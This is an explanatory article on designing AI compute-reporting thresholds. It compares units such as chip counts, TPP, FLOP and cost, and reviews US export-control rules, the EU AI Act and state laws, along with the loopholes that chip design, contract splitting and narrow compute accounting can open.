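# How to define AI compute-reporting thresholds that payment and contract form cannot defeat

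## What a compute-reporting threshold measures and who reports

A compute-reporting threshold is an amount of computing power for training or running AI models above which someone must notify a government. This computing power, called compute, comes mostly from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which work together by the thousand in data centres.

An AI developer can buy such chips and house them, or rent them. A buyer pays for the hardware, the building and the electricity, and keeps the capacity for as long as the chips last. A renter pays a cloud provider, usually by the chip-hour, which is one chip made available for one hour. Providers include general cloud companies and neoclouds, which do little except rent out AI chips. SemiAnalysis, which published *The Great GPU Shortage*, tracks rental prices for on-demand use and for contracts of one month to five years. Five years of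 exclusive use gives a developer much of what ownership would, so a rule that covers only chip purchases leaves out a large part of the market.

Governments want notice of large amounts of compute because outsiders can count compute before a model exists, and because it roughly indicates what the model will be able to do. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a compute threshold as "a proxy for a model's capabilities". When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it said it wanted to know how many US companies were building, planned to build, or had the hardware to build the most powerful general-purpose models. It also wanted to judge whether military suppliers could rely on those models, how well developers guarded them against theft, and what hostile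 states or groups might do with them.

Under a duty to report, the purchase stays lawful and the only obligation is to provide information, while a licence requirement forbids the purchase until the government permits it. Both need a definition of "a large amount", and defining it raises nearly the same problems in each case.

### The five parts of a threshold

Anyone drafting a threshold must specify five things: the quantity counted, the event that starts the duty to report, the person whose purchases count, the period, and who must report. The BIS proposal of September 2024 is a useful example because it is short and specifies all five.

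A drafter can set a reporting threshold in chips, the combined speed of chips, computing operations, or money. The BIS proposal used operations and set two thresholds. The first measured work done and covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The second measured capacity, whether or not anybody used it, and covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which had a threshold of 10^23 operations, to a separate survey.

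The event that triggers a report could be contract signing, delivery, first access, payment or the start of training. In the Federal Register text, it is "conducting" a training run above the threshold, "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above it, or planning to do either within six months. Plans are included because a report on a finished run reaches the government after the model exists. However, the duty to report then depends on what a company intends, which an authority can rarely check.

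BIS proposed to apply the reporting requirement to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches. The proposal has no rule for adding a subsidiary's compute to its parent's. Under a literal reading, two sister companies that each stay below the threshold have nothing to report, even if their combined compute exceeds it.

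The counting period and the reporting period are easy to confuse. BIS tied counting to the training run, so operations would accumulate for as long as the run lasted. It made reporting quarterly, and a notice due on 15 April would list everything planned until 15 October. After reporting, a company with nothing new to add would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop filing. A rule that counts purchases rather than training runs needs its own counting period, because "10,000 chips" means little unless the rule specifies whether the buyer took them in one month or over three years.

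BIS placed the duty to report on the developer and on the holder of the cluster. A cloud provider with a large enough cluster would have had to report the cluster but not each customer's rental. The proposed definitions also do not settle whether a customer who rents a whole cluster has come "into possession" of it.

The choice of reporter matters because each candidate knows different things. A chip seller knows what it shipped and to whom, but may not know who uses the chips afterwards. A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer has and for how long, but often not what for. Only the developer knows how many operations went into a given model. Under the export-control rule that BIS issued in November 2026, the seller has to ask the provider for information about its customers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects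 exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, and to treat a data centre that cannot or will not supply enough information as a warning sign.

Under the 2024 proposal, a company's first notice would have been a short email. BIS would then have sent questions about training activities, security, ownership of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a model learns) and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. The thresholds came from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which the proposal was meant to carry out. BIS noted that the order's minimum threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. A lower threshold would have covered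 more of the market and created more paperwork, but the five parts would have been the same.

### One purchase in four units

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days and pays in cash. Four formulas convert this purchase into the units that rules and contracts use.

- Chip-hours = chips × days × 24. Here, 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million.
- Aggregate TPP = chips × the TPP of one chip. Here, 10,000 × 15,824 = about 158 million.
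- FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation. Here, 10,000 × 989 trillion × 7.776 million × 0.40 = about 3.1 × 10^25.
- Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour. Here, 21.6 million × $2.74 = about $59 million.

Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (989 × 16 for the H100). FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

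Aggregate TPP is 158 million whether the developer rents the chips for a week or a year, while chip-hours, FLOP and cost all increase with the length of the rental. The FLOP figure also depends on an assumed utilisation rate, which invoices do not show. The same rental yields 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.8 × 10^25 at 50%.

The rental's price also depends on which rate is used and when. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) took the $2.74 from an index of neocloud transactions in mid-October 2026. The median advertised rate that week was $3.53, based on a preliminary count of only 36 listings, and at that rate the rental costs about $76 million. H100 rents rose 35% over the year, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If the transaction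 index rose by the same percentage, which is only a guess since the two series have different makers, the same rental would have cost around $44 million in January. A $50 million reporting threshold would then have applied to it in October but not in January.

### Redesign, avoidance and concealment

Suppose the provider has only 5,000 chips free, and the developer takes those for 180 days instead. Chip-hours and FLOP stay the same, as does the cost at a constant hourly price, but aggregate TPP halves to 79 million. A threshold of 100 million TPP would now miss the deal. The fault would lie in the choice of unit, because the developer has only made an ordinary, lawful commercial change.

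Now suppose that all 10,000 chips are available, but the developer has two subsidiaries sign for 5,000 each because the reporting threshold lies between 5,000 and 10,000. Every document is true, and the arrangement may satisfy the letter of the rule, but the developer split the transaction only to avoid reporting it. This form of avoidance, dividing one transaction into several smaller ones, is called structuring. Avoidance becomes concealment when someone misstates or withholds a fact that the rule requires, such as the identity of the real customer.

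Redesign, avoidance and lying call for different remedies. A better unit addresses redesign, unless the authority decides it can accept the loss. Avoidance calls for an aggregation rule, which adds related purchases together, and perhaps an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards an arrangement made to escape reporting and looks at what the parties did in substance. These measures do little against lying, for which an authority needs records, inspections and penalties. A definition that gives the right answer without any inquiry into motive is valuable, because motive is hard to prove and two contracts for 5,000 chips look the same whatever the reason for them.

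US export controls show what happens when a rule leaves the matter open. By the mid-2020s the law barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips by the hour in other countries, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. That reading had some official support. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because it shipped nothing to the user. Under that advice, renting abroad was a permitted redesign of the transaction.

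In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now describes its purpose as stopping circumvention and maintains that its October 2023 rule already covered such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and that seems right. Mentioning rental in the 2023 rule would have avoided the dispute.

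### The rules and their present status

The table gives the main rules as they stood in late November 2026.

| Rule | Unit and line | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023) | 10^26 training operations; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Developer or cluster holder | Revoked January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal (US, September 2024) | The same two figures | Developer or cluster holder | Proposal; no final rule known |
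| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in training | Provider of the model | In application for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 training operations | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 training operations | Developer | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training operations | Developer | State bill; enactment unconfirmed |
| BIS remote-access rule (US, November 2026) | 12 million aggregate TPP | Exporter, or whoever later transfers the chips or changes their use | In force since 19 November 2026; requires a licence |

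The same 90-day rental exceeds some of these thresholds and falls below others. At 40% utilisation, it provides 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the 10^26 threshold, which would take about 293 days to reach. Even if every chip ran at full speed throughout the 90 days, the total would be only 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the assumed precision. At 40% utilisation, the developer would reach the European threshold of 10^25 on about the thirtieth day. That date assumes the developer uses all the chips to train one model. If it instead uses them to run finished models for customers, the training count stays at zero.

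The chips' capacity is about a tenth of the 10^20 threshold for clusters, but thirteen times the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule. By the arithmetic above, some 760 H100s are enough to cross the TPP threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch. The licence requirement would still not affect most renters, because it applies to data centres that supply compute to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

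None of the rules in the table requires a cloud provider to tell a government that a customer has rented a great deal of compute, and no such general duty appears to be in force in the United States. BIS based its 2024 proposal on Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as unfinished that November, two months before the order was revoked.

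The remaining reporting requirements are narrow and tied to chip exports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its export licence policy for certain chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the change requires exporters to give BIS lists of intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia or six other places. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, adds a reporting condition for chips that go to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Neither applies to a US developer that rents 10,000 H100s in the United States from a US provider. Malaysia may soon require more. According to The Vanguard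 USA, its trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

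## Thresholds set in chips and installed capacity

The easiest threshold to write is a number of chips, which can be checked against sellers' invoices or counted at customs. But chips get faster, so the same number provides more computing power over time. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its successor, the H100, performs at most 989 trillion. A reporting threshold of 10,000 chips would cover a buyer of 10,000 A100s but not a buyer of 9,999 H100s, who gets more than three times as much computing power. A company could also stop reporting while its capacity grew by replacing its old chips with fewer, faster ones. The count itself can be unclear if the rule doesn't define "chip", because Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, joins two pieces of silicon in one package that could be counted as one chip or two.

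### The TPP formula

The US remedy is to count speed instead. In its October 2023 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined a chip's total processing performance as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The result is summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, for the multiply-accumulate step, D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training or running a model. The formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets conventionally count that step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a figure taken from a data sheet already includes the doubling. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied.

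For the H100, the formula gives nearly the same answer in both of the common number formats:

- At 16 bits: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824
- At 8 bits: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's speed, so its TPP stays the same apart from rounding. If the threshold used speed alone, a seller could choose the format that kept a sale below it. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, BIS uses the highest value.

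BIS also uses the theoretical peak that the manufacturer advertises, so nobody has to test the chip or find out how heavily it is used. It excludes the higher rates that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data (sparsity). Nvidia also advertises those rates for the H100, and counting them would double its TPP to about 31,700. BIS added these details after companies complained that its 2022 rule, which used a rougher version of the same calculation, didn't define an "operation". BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

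Applicants for a licence to export AI chips must state the aggregate TPP, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs-information site. About 10,000 A100s or 3,160 H100s would reach a threshold of 50 million TPP. The sum has to include chips inside servers and other equipment. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with a single controlled chip, and BIS refused because sellers could then build chips into larger products to get around the rule.

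A speed formula also goes out of date, though more slowly than a chip count. For years the United States rated computers by "composite theoretical performance". The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that government departments dropped this formula because it had not kept up with computer design. It did not adequately distinguish cheap off-the-shelf systems from specialised vector computers, which mattered more to national security. TPP has a comparable weakness because it leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The authority should be able to update the formula without new legislation.

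### Chips designed to the threshold

The clearest case of products designed to a threshold began on 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied to a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length, was at least 4,800. The A100 met both conditions, with a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second and a product of 4,992.

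A month later, Chinese sellers were advertising a chip called the A800. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported for Reuters that its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told her that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second claim mattered because BIS had also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach the higher rate. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* cited reports that the chip's other main specifications matched or nearly matched the A100's. Nvidia made a similar change to the H100 and sold the result as the H800, and Fortune (2023) called the changes to the two chips a "clever tweak".

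Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the slower link was a clear downgrade for data centres where thousands of chips work together. But BIS concluded within a year that some chips outside its 2022 test could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so the downgrade, though real, was too small to serve the rule's purpose.

Nvidia did this openly, and the A800 was below the limit. The rule's flaw was that it joined two conditions with "and". A manufacturer can escape any such rule by failing whichever condition sacrifices less of its product's value. Slowing the link preserved the chip's arithmetic speed, which was most of what customers were paying for.

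The October 2023 rule dropped the link condition, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) explains, and replaced it with two tiers based on TPP and performance density. BIS told one commenter that it had kept the condition, but the new control text has no such test.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
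| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

With the A100's arithmetic speed, the A800 belongs in the upper tier whatever its link speed.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from assembling many small chips that together match a restricted one. Suppose a manufacturer offers a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres. Four of them match an H100, and each has a TPP below 4,800. But the density is 10, so the chip is in the upper tier. To bring the density below 5.92, the manufacturer would have to spread the same circuits over at least 676 square millimetres, and the chip would still be in the lower tier. Avoiding both tiers would take more than 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the area of an H100. Because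 silicon is expensive, this redesign would cost much more than slowing a link.

These tiers still leave gaps. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both tiers at any density, and ten of them can roughly match an H100. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 is also outside both if its density is below 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met those conditions with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Designers can aim just below any limit on the individual chip. A reporting threshold can avoid most of this problem by adding up the TPP of all the AI chips a buyer obtains, including small ones.

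BIS let sellers ship lower-tier data-centre chips, but not upper-tier ones, to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed destinations without a licence if they notified it before the first shipment under a purchase order. BIS then had 25 days to review the notice and could refuse. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) kept this exception for shipments that need notice and created a separate one for those that don't. A reporting band just below a licensing limit is worth copying, because the authority learns of products designed to fall just under the limit before they ship.

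### Extra conditions in cluster definitions

Drafters have made the same mistake with whole clusters. Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 BIS proposal both set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, then added a condition about the network between the machines. The order covered only clusters networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and the proposal only those at over 300 (Mayer Brown, 2024). The order also counted only machines in a single data centre, a condition BIS left out.

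Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition* quotes the proposed definition, which covers machines "transitively connected" by such a network, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, gives the same two figures. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to one cluster. A company therefore cannot argue that A and C are in separate clusters because they have no direct link. But if the only link between two halves of a data centre is slow, the halves still count as separate clusters. A company with 120,000 H100s split evenly between two such halves has two clusters of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second each, counting at 16 bits, and on a literal reading it reports neither.

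That arrangement may be innocent, since the halves may be in separate buildings or may run copies of finished models that don't need to communicate. The definition also leaves unclear whether the 300 gigabits refer to one cable or to all the cables leaving a machine. In a server with eight network connections, the two readings can differ by a factor of eight. BIS also raised the order's figure from 100 to 300, which left out every cluster with a network speed in between.

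The capacity figure also doesn't specify a bit length. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but about 50,500 are enough at 8 bits. A company with 60,000 could therefore argue that it was below the threshold, and the government could argue that it was above. Setting the figure at 1.6 billion TPP, which is the same capacity at 16 bits, would remove the ambiguity.

Other definitions have conditions of this kind. BIS's 2022 rule defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS equated that volume with 6,400 square feet of floor. The 2023 rule left out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that manufacturers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so that ordinary consumer chips would not come under control as they got faster.

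| Definition | Added condition | What it leaves out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip control, October 2022 | Link of at least 600 gigabytes per second | Equally fast chips with slower links | Count arithmetic speed alone |
| Supercomputer, October 2022 | Capacity within 41,600 cubic feet | The same machines spaced further apart | Count by holder, not by volume |
| Chip control, October 2023 | Below 4,800 TPP, design or marketing for data centres | Chips sold for other uses but installed in data centres | Count chips where they are installed |
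| Executive Order 14110 | One data centre; network over 100 gigabits per second | Several sites; slower networks | Count all machines under one holder's control |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | Network over 300 gigabits per second | Slower networks | Ask for the network speed in the report |

It seems better to count every chip a company holds and have the company describe the network in its report than to count only chips that meet a networking condition. The condition has a reasonable basis, since chips that exchange data slowly are poorly suited to training one large model together, and without it a cloud company's entire stock of chips could count as one cluster. That would be a serious objection to a licence requirement, but a reporting duty that covers too much just creates paperwork, and BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be above its thresholds. Where an exemption is unavoidable, it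 should have a ceiling. BIS set one for chips marketed for other uses, so the manufacturer's marketing cannot exempt a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

### A limit that accumulates over a year

A buyer can accumulate a large number of chips through many small deliveries, which a limit on each delivery would miss. BIS addressed this in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with an exception for small volumes.

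According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the exception allowed each ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s or 5,400 A100s. Exporters could split this amount into any number of shipments, but all shipments in a year counted toward the same limit. Because the limit was in TPP, buyers could not get around it by switching to a faster chip.

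BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still contain instructions for countries with a TPP allocation. The exception's design is still worth borrowing for a reporting threshold, with some fixes.

One repair concerns the calendar year. A recipient could take 1,690 H100s in December and as many again in January, and hold 3,380 within weeks without exceeding either year's limit. Counting over any twelve consecutive months prevents this. Another concerns who keeps the count. The limit belonged to the recipient, but an exporter knows only its own shipments. If three exporters each send 600 H100s, the recipient has 1,800 and is over the limit, yet each exporter's records show 600. Either the buyer must give every seller its running total, or the authority must keep the total itself. (Related companies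 that order separately need an aggregation rule besides.)

An annual limit also covers only what a recipient adds each year, so one that stayed just within it for five years would end up with about 8,500 H100s, or 134 million TPP. A second threshold, on the total a company holds, would cover slow accumulation.

### Time, idle chips and services

Even a well-drafted capacity threshold does not account for how long the chips are in use. A purchase of 750 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 11.9 million, would fall just below a threshold of 12 million but supply 32.9 million chip-hours over five years. The 90-day rental of 10,000 H100s supplies 21.6 million chip-hours, about a third less, but has thirteen times the aggregate TPP. A capacity threshold therefore ranks the two in the wrong order for an authority that wants to know how much total computing each buyer can do. The ranking is still useful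 for identifying who could train a large model quickly, since 750 chips would need more than three years to do what 10,000 do in 90 days.

Capacity also includes idle chips. A company may have thousands in storage while it waits for a power connection, or keep spares to replace chips that fail. An authority that wants early warning should count these chips, because they can be put to use at short notice, and ask the holder to state how many chips are running. Counting only chips in operation would add another condition of the kind that let the A800 through, since a company could leave chips unplugged until the reporting date had passed.

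Thresholds set in installed capacity are harder to apply to services. Suppose a customer buys a million chip-hours of H100 time, to be used within 30 days. The provider can supply them with 1,389 chips running all month, which is 22 million TPP, or with 10,000 chips running for 100 hours, which is 158 million TPP. The contract may leave that choice to the provider, and the customer may never learn which it made. Other customers pay for a finished training job or for the amount of text a model produces, and their contracts need not mention chips. These customers have no installed capacity and cannot work out a TPP figure. Only the provider knows which chips did the work, so the provider has to do the reporting, and the amount reported for each customer has to include hours as well as TPP.

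## Thresholds set in computing operations

A threshold set in operations is based on the work that chips do, so it applies equally whether a developer owns the chips, rents them or has someone else run the training job. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Californian one of 10^26 both apply to training a single model. Invoices and customs forms do not list operations, so someone has to calculate them, and the result depends on the method, a few assumptions and how much of the developer's work the total includes.

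### Two ways to count

Developers can count from the model or from the hardware, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The model-based formula is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that make up a model's training text. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change (the backward pass). One of the Commission's examples, Model A, has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

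The hardware-based formula is the one already applied to the 90-day rental: chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation. The Commission's Model H took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that makes 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. (The Commission gives 6.5.)

The two methods should give roughly the same total for the same training run. The 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the 90-day rental would be enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 12.8 trillion tokens. An authority that asks for both sets of figures can check one against the other, and a large gap would be a reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

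The model-based formula overstates the training compute of mixture-of-experts models if it counts every parameter, because each token passes through only some of them. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, on 15 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting the active ones gives 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. The smaller figure is right because it reflects the arithmetic that the chips perform. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft from the Commission's AI unit, specified active parameters. The final version refers to total parameters but limits the formula to some "dense" models, in which every parameter is active. A new rule should specify active parameters.

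### Number formats and utilisation

The number format affects only the hardware-based count, because the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The model-based count stays the same because the same model and data need the same number of operations in either format. The table shows five results for the 90-day rental.

| Number format | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
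| 16-bit | 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit | 100% | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 100% | 1.5 × 10^26 |

Only the last figure exceeds 10^26, and no real training run would reach it. But if a rule on purchases refers only to "operations", a cautious provider could use the last row and report the rental, while a reluctant one could use the first row and not report it. The rule therefore has to specify both the number format and the utilisation rate.

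For training runs, the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This is reasonable when a developer reports on its own model, because the developer knows which format it used and can measure utilisation. But a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic will reach the threshold sooner on the same chips. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, whereas California's law covers "integer or floating-point" ones. California's wording is safer because chips can also do integer arithmetic.

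The final guidelines allow estimates to be off by 30%, provided they reflect the developer's best judgement. The AI Office draft had presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. With the 30% margin, a developer could estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, use 1.17 × 10^25 and send no notice beforehand. Requiring notice of any estimate above 7.7 × 10^24 would fix this, because a 30% error could take such a run past the threshold.

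### What the two laws add together

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its ..." exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, this total includes computation used for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the main training run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on selected data).

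California's law applies to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes compute for "the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ...". Orrick's list doesn't include synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute used to generate synthetic training text doesn't count toward the total.

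European developers must estimate a model's training compute before pre-training starts, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Developers who expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring their total, because later fine-tuning could push it over. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "cumulative" means.

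### What a narrow count leaves out

Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that a developer could stop training just below a threshold, resume on general-purpose data and call the rest fine-tuning. It suggests counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several.

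They derive the 15% from published data on how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The error varies by about 1% from run to run, so an improvement must be about 2% before one can be confident it is real. In those data, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. They chose a minimum because most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute and tens of thousands of modified models were already in circulation.

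The exemption would leave a small gap. A developer could train with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune with another 13% and reach 1.02 × 10^26 without reporting. It seems simpler to have the original developer count everything, since it tracks its compute anyway, and to keep the exemption for outsiders. The European Commission does roughly this. Another company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for models classed as posing systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. (Several companies that each add slightly less need an aggregation rule.)

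A harder case is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Counting only the student's training can leave out most of the compute behind its abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student below the threshold. They propose either treating the student as above the threshold whenever its teacher is, or adjusting the count for compute savings of up to about tenfold.

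The tenfold figure is weakly supported. It comes partly from students that are about ten times smaller than their teachers, but that size difference doesn't show how much compute an equally good model would need without a teacher. One cited experiment does make that comparison, and its best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. The savings of about ten times cited from reinforcement learning come from reusing trained agents, which is a different technique. Applying the duty to the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold avoids having to choose a factor.

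Generating synthetic data, which one model produces to train another, can also take a lot of compute. Each token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate one trillion tokens. If the developer needs one trillion tokens but keeps only one in ten, the model must generate ten trillion. That takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the whole European threshold. A rule that counted only the compute used to generate the tokens kept for training would leave out nine-tenths of that.

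A developer can also build a larger model from a smaller one it has already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos call this model expansion and estimate that it saves between 20% and 76% of training compute. The saving creates a loophole only if the total excludes the compute used to train the smaller model.

Finally, training thresholds don't count inference, the computation a finished model performs to answer questions. Letting a model compute for longer on each answer can make up for less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of inference usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes match one trained with 10^26, but each answer would cost at least 100 times as much to produce. The expense makes this unattractive for a product with millions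 of users, but less so for someone who needs a few very good answers. A developer can't include this compute in a training total because it depends on how people use the model later.

### Seven accounting principles

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a general answer to the question of what to count:

1. Count all the cost and compute that the developer spends on the way to the final system.
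2. Leave out what it took to make existing resources that are openly available for free.
3. Leave out activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the duty.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

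A developer could exploit the second principle by publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. The third principle could lead companies to label ordinary training as safety work, so developers would have to justify each exemption in the itemised report.

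Their main disagreement with earlier guidance is over the first principle. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, published advice on measuring compute. Casper and colleagues object that this advice lets a developer leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say this budget left out the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 partly learned.

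Casper and colleagues also criticise the existing guidance for excluding discarded branches of a project and recomputation. In recomputation, chips delete intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Repeating every forward pass raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight, an increase of a third. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft with counting teacher models, but its section on cumulative compute mentions synthetic data and combined models without naming teacher models. The final guidelines came out after their paper.

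| Item | Casper and colleagues | AI Office draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public synthetic data | Count | Count | Count, including rejected samples |
| Training of a teacher model | Count | Not named | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Count | Leave out tests before the main run | Leave out if only people learn from them |
| Recomputation to save memory | Count | Not named | Leave out |
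| Reused or merged model weights | Count, unless openly available | Count | Count |

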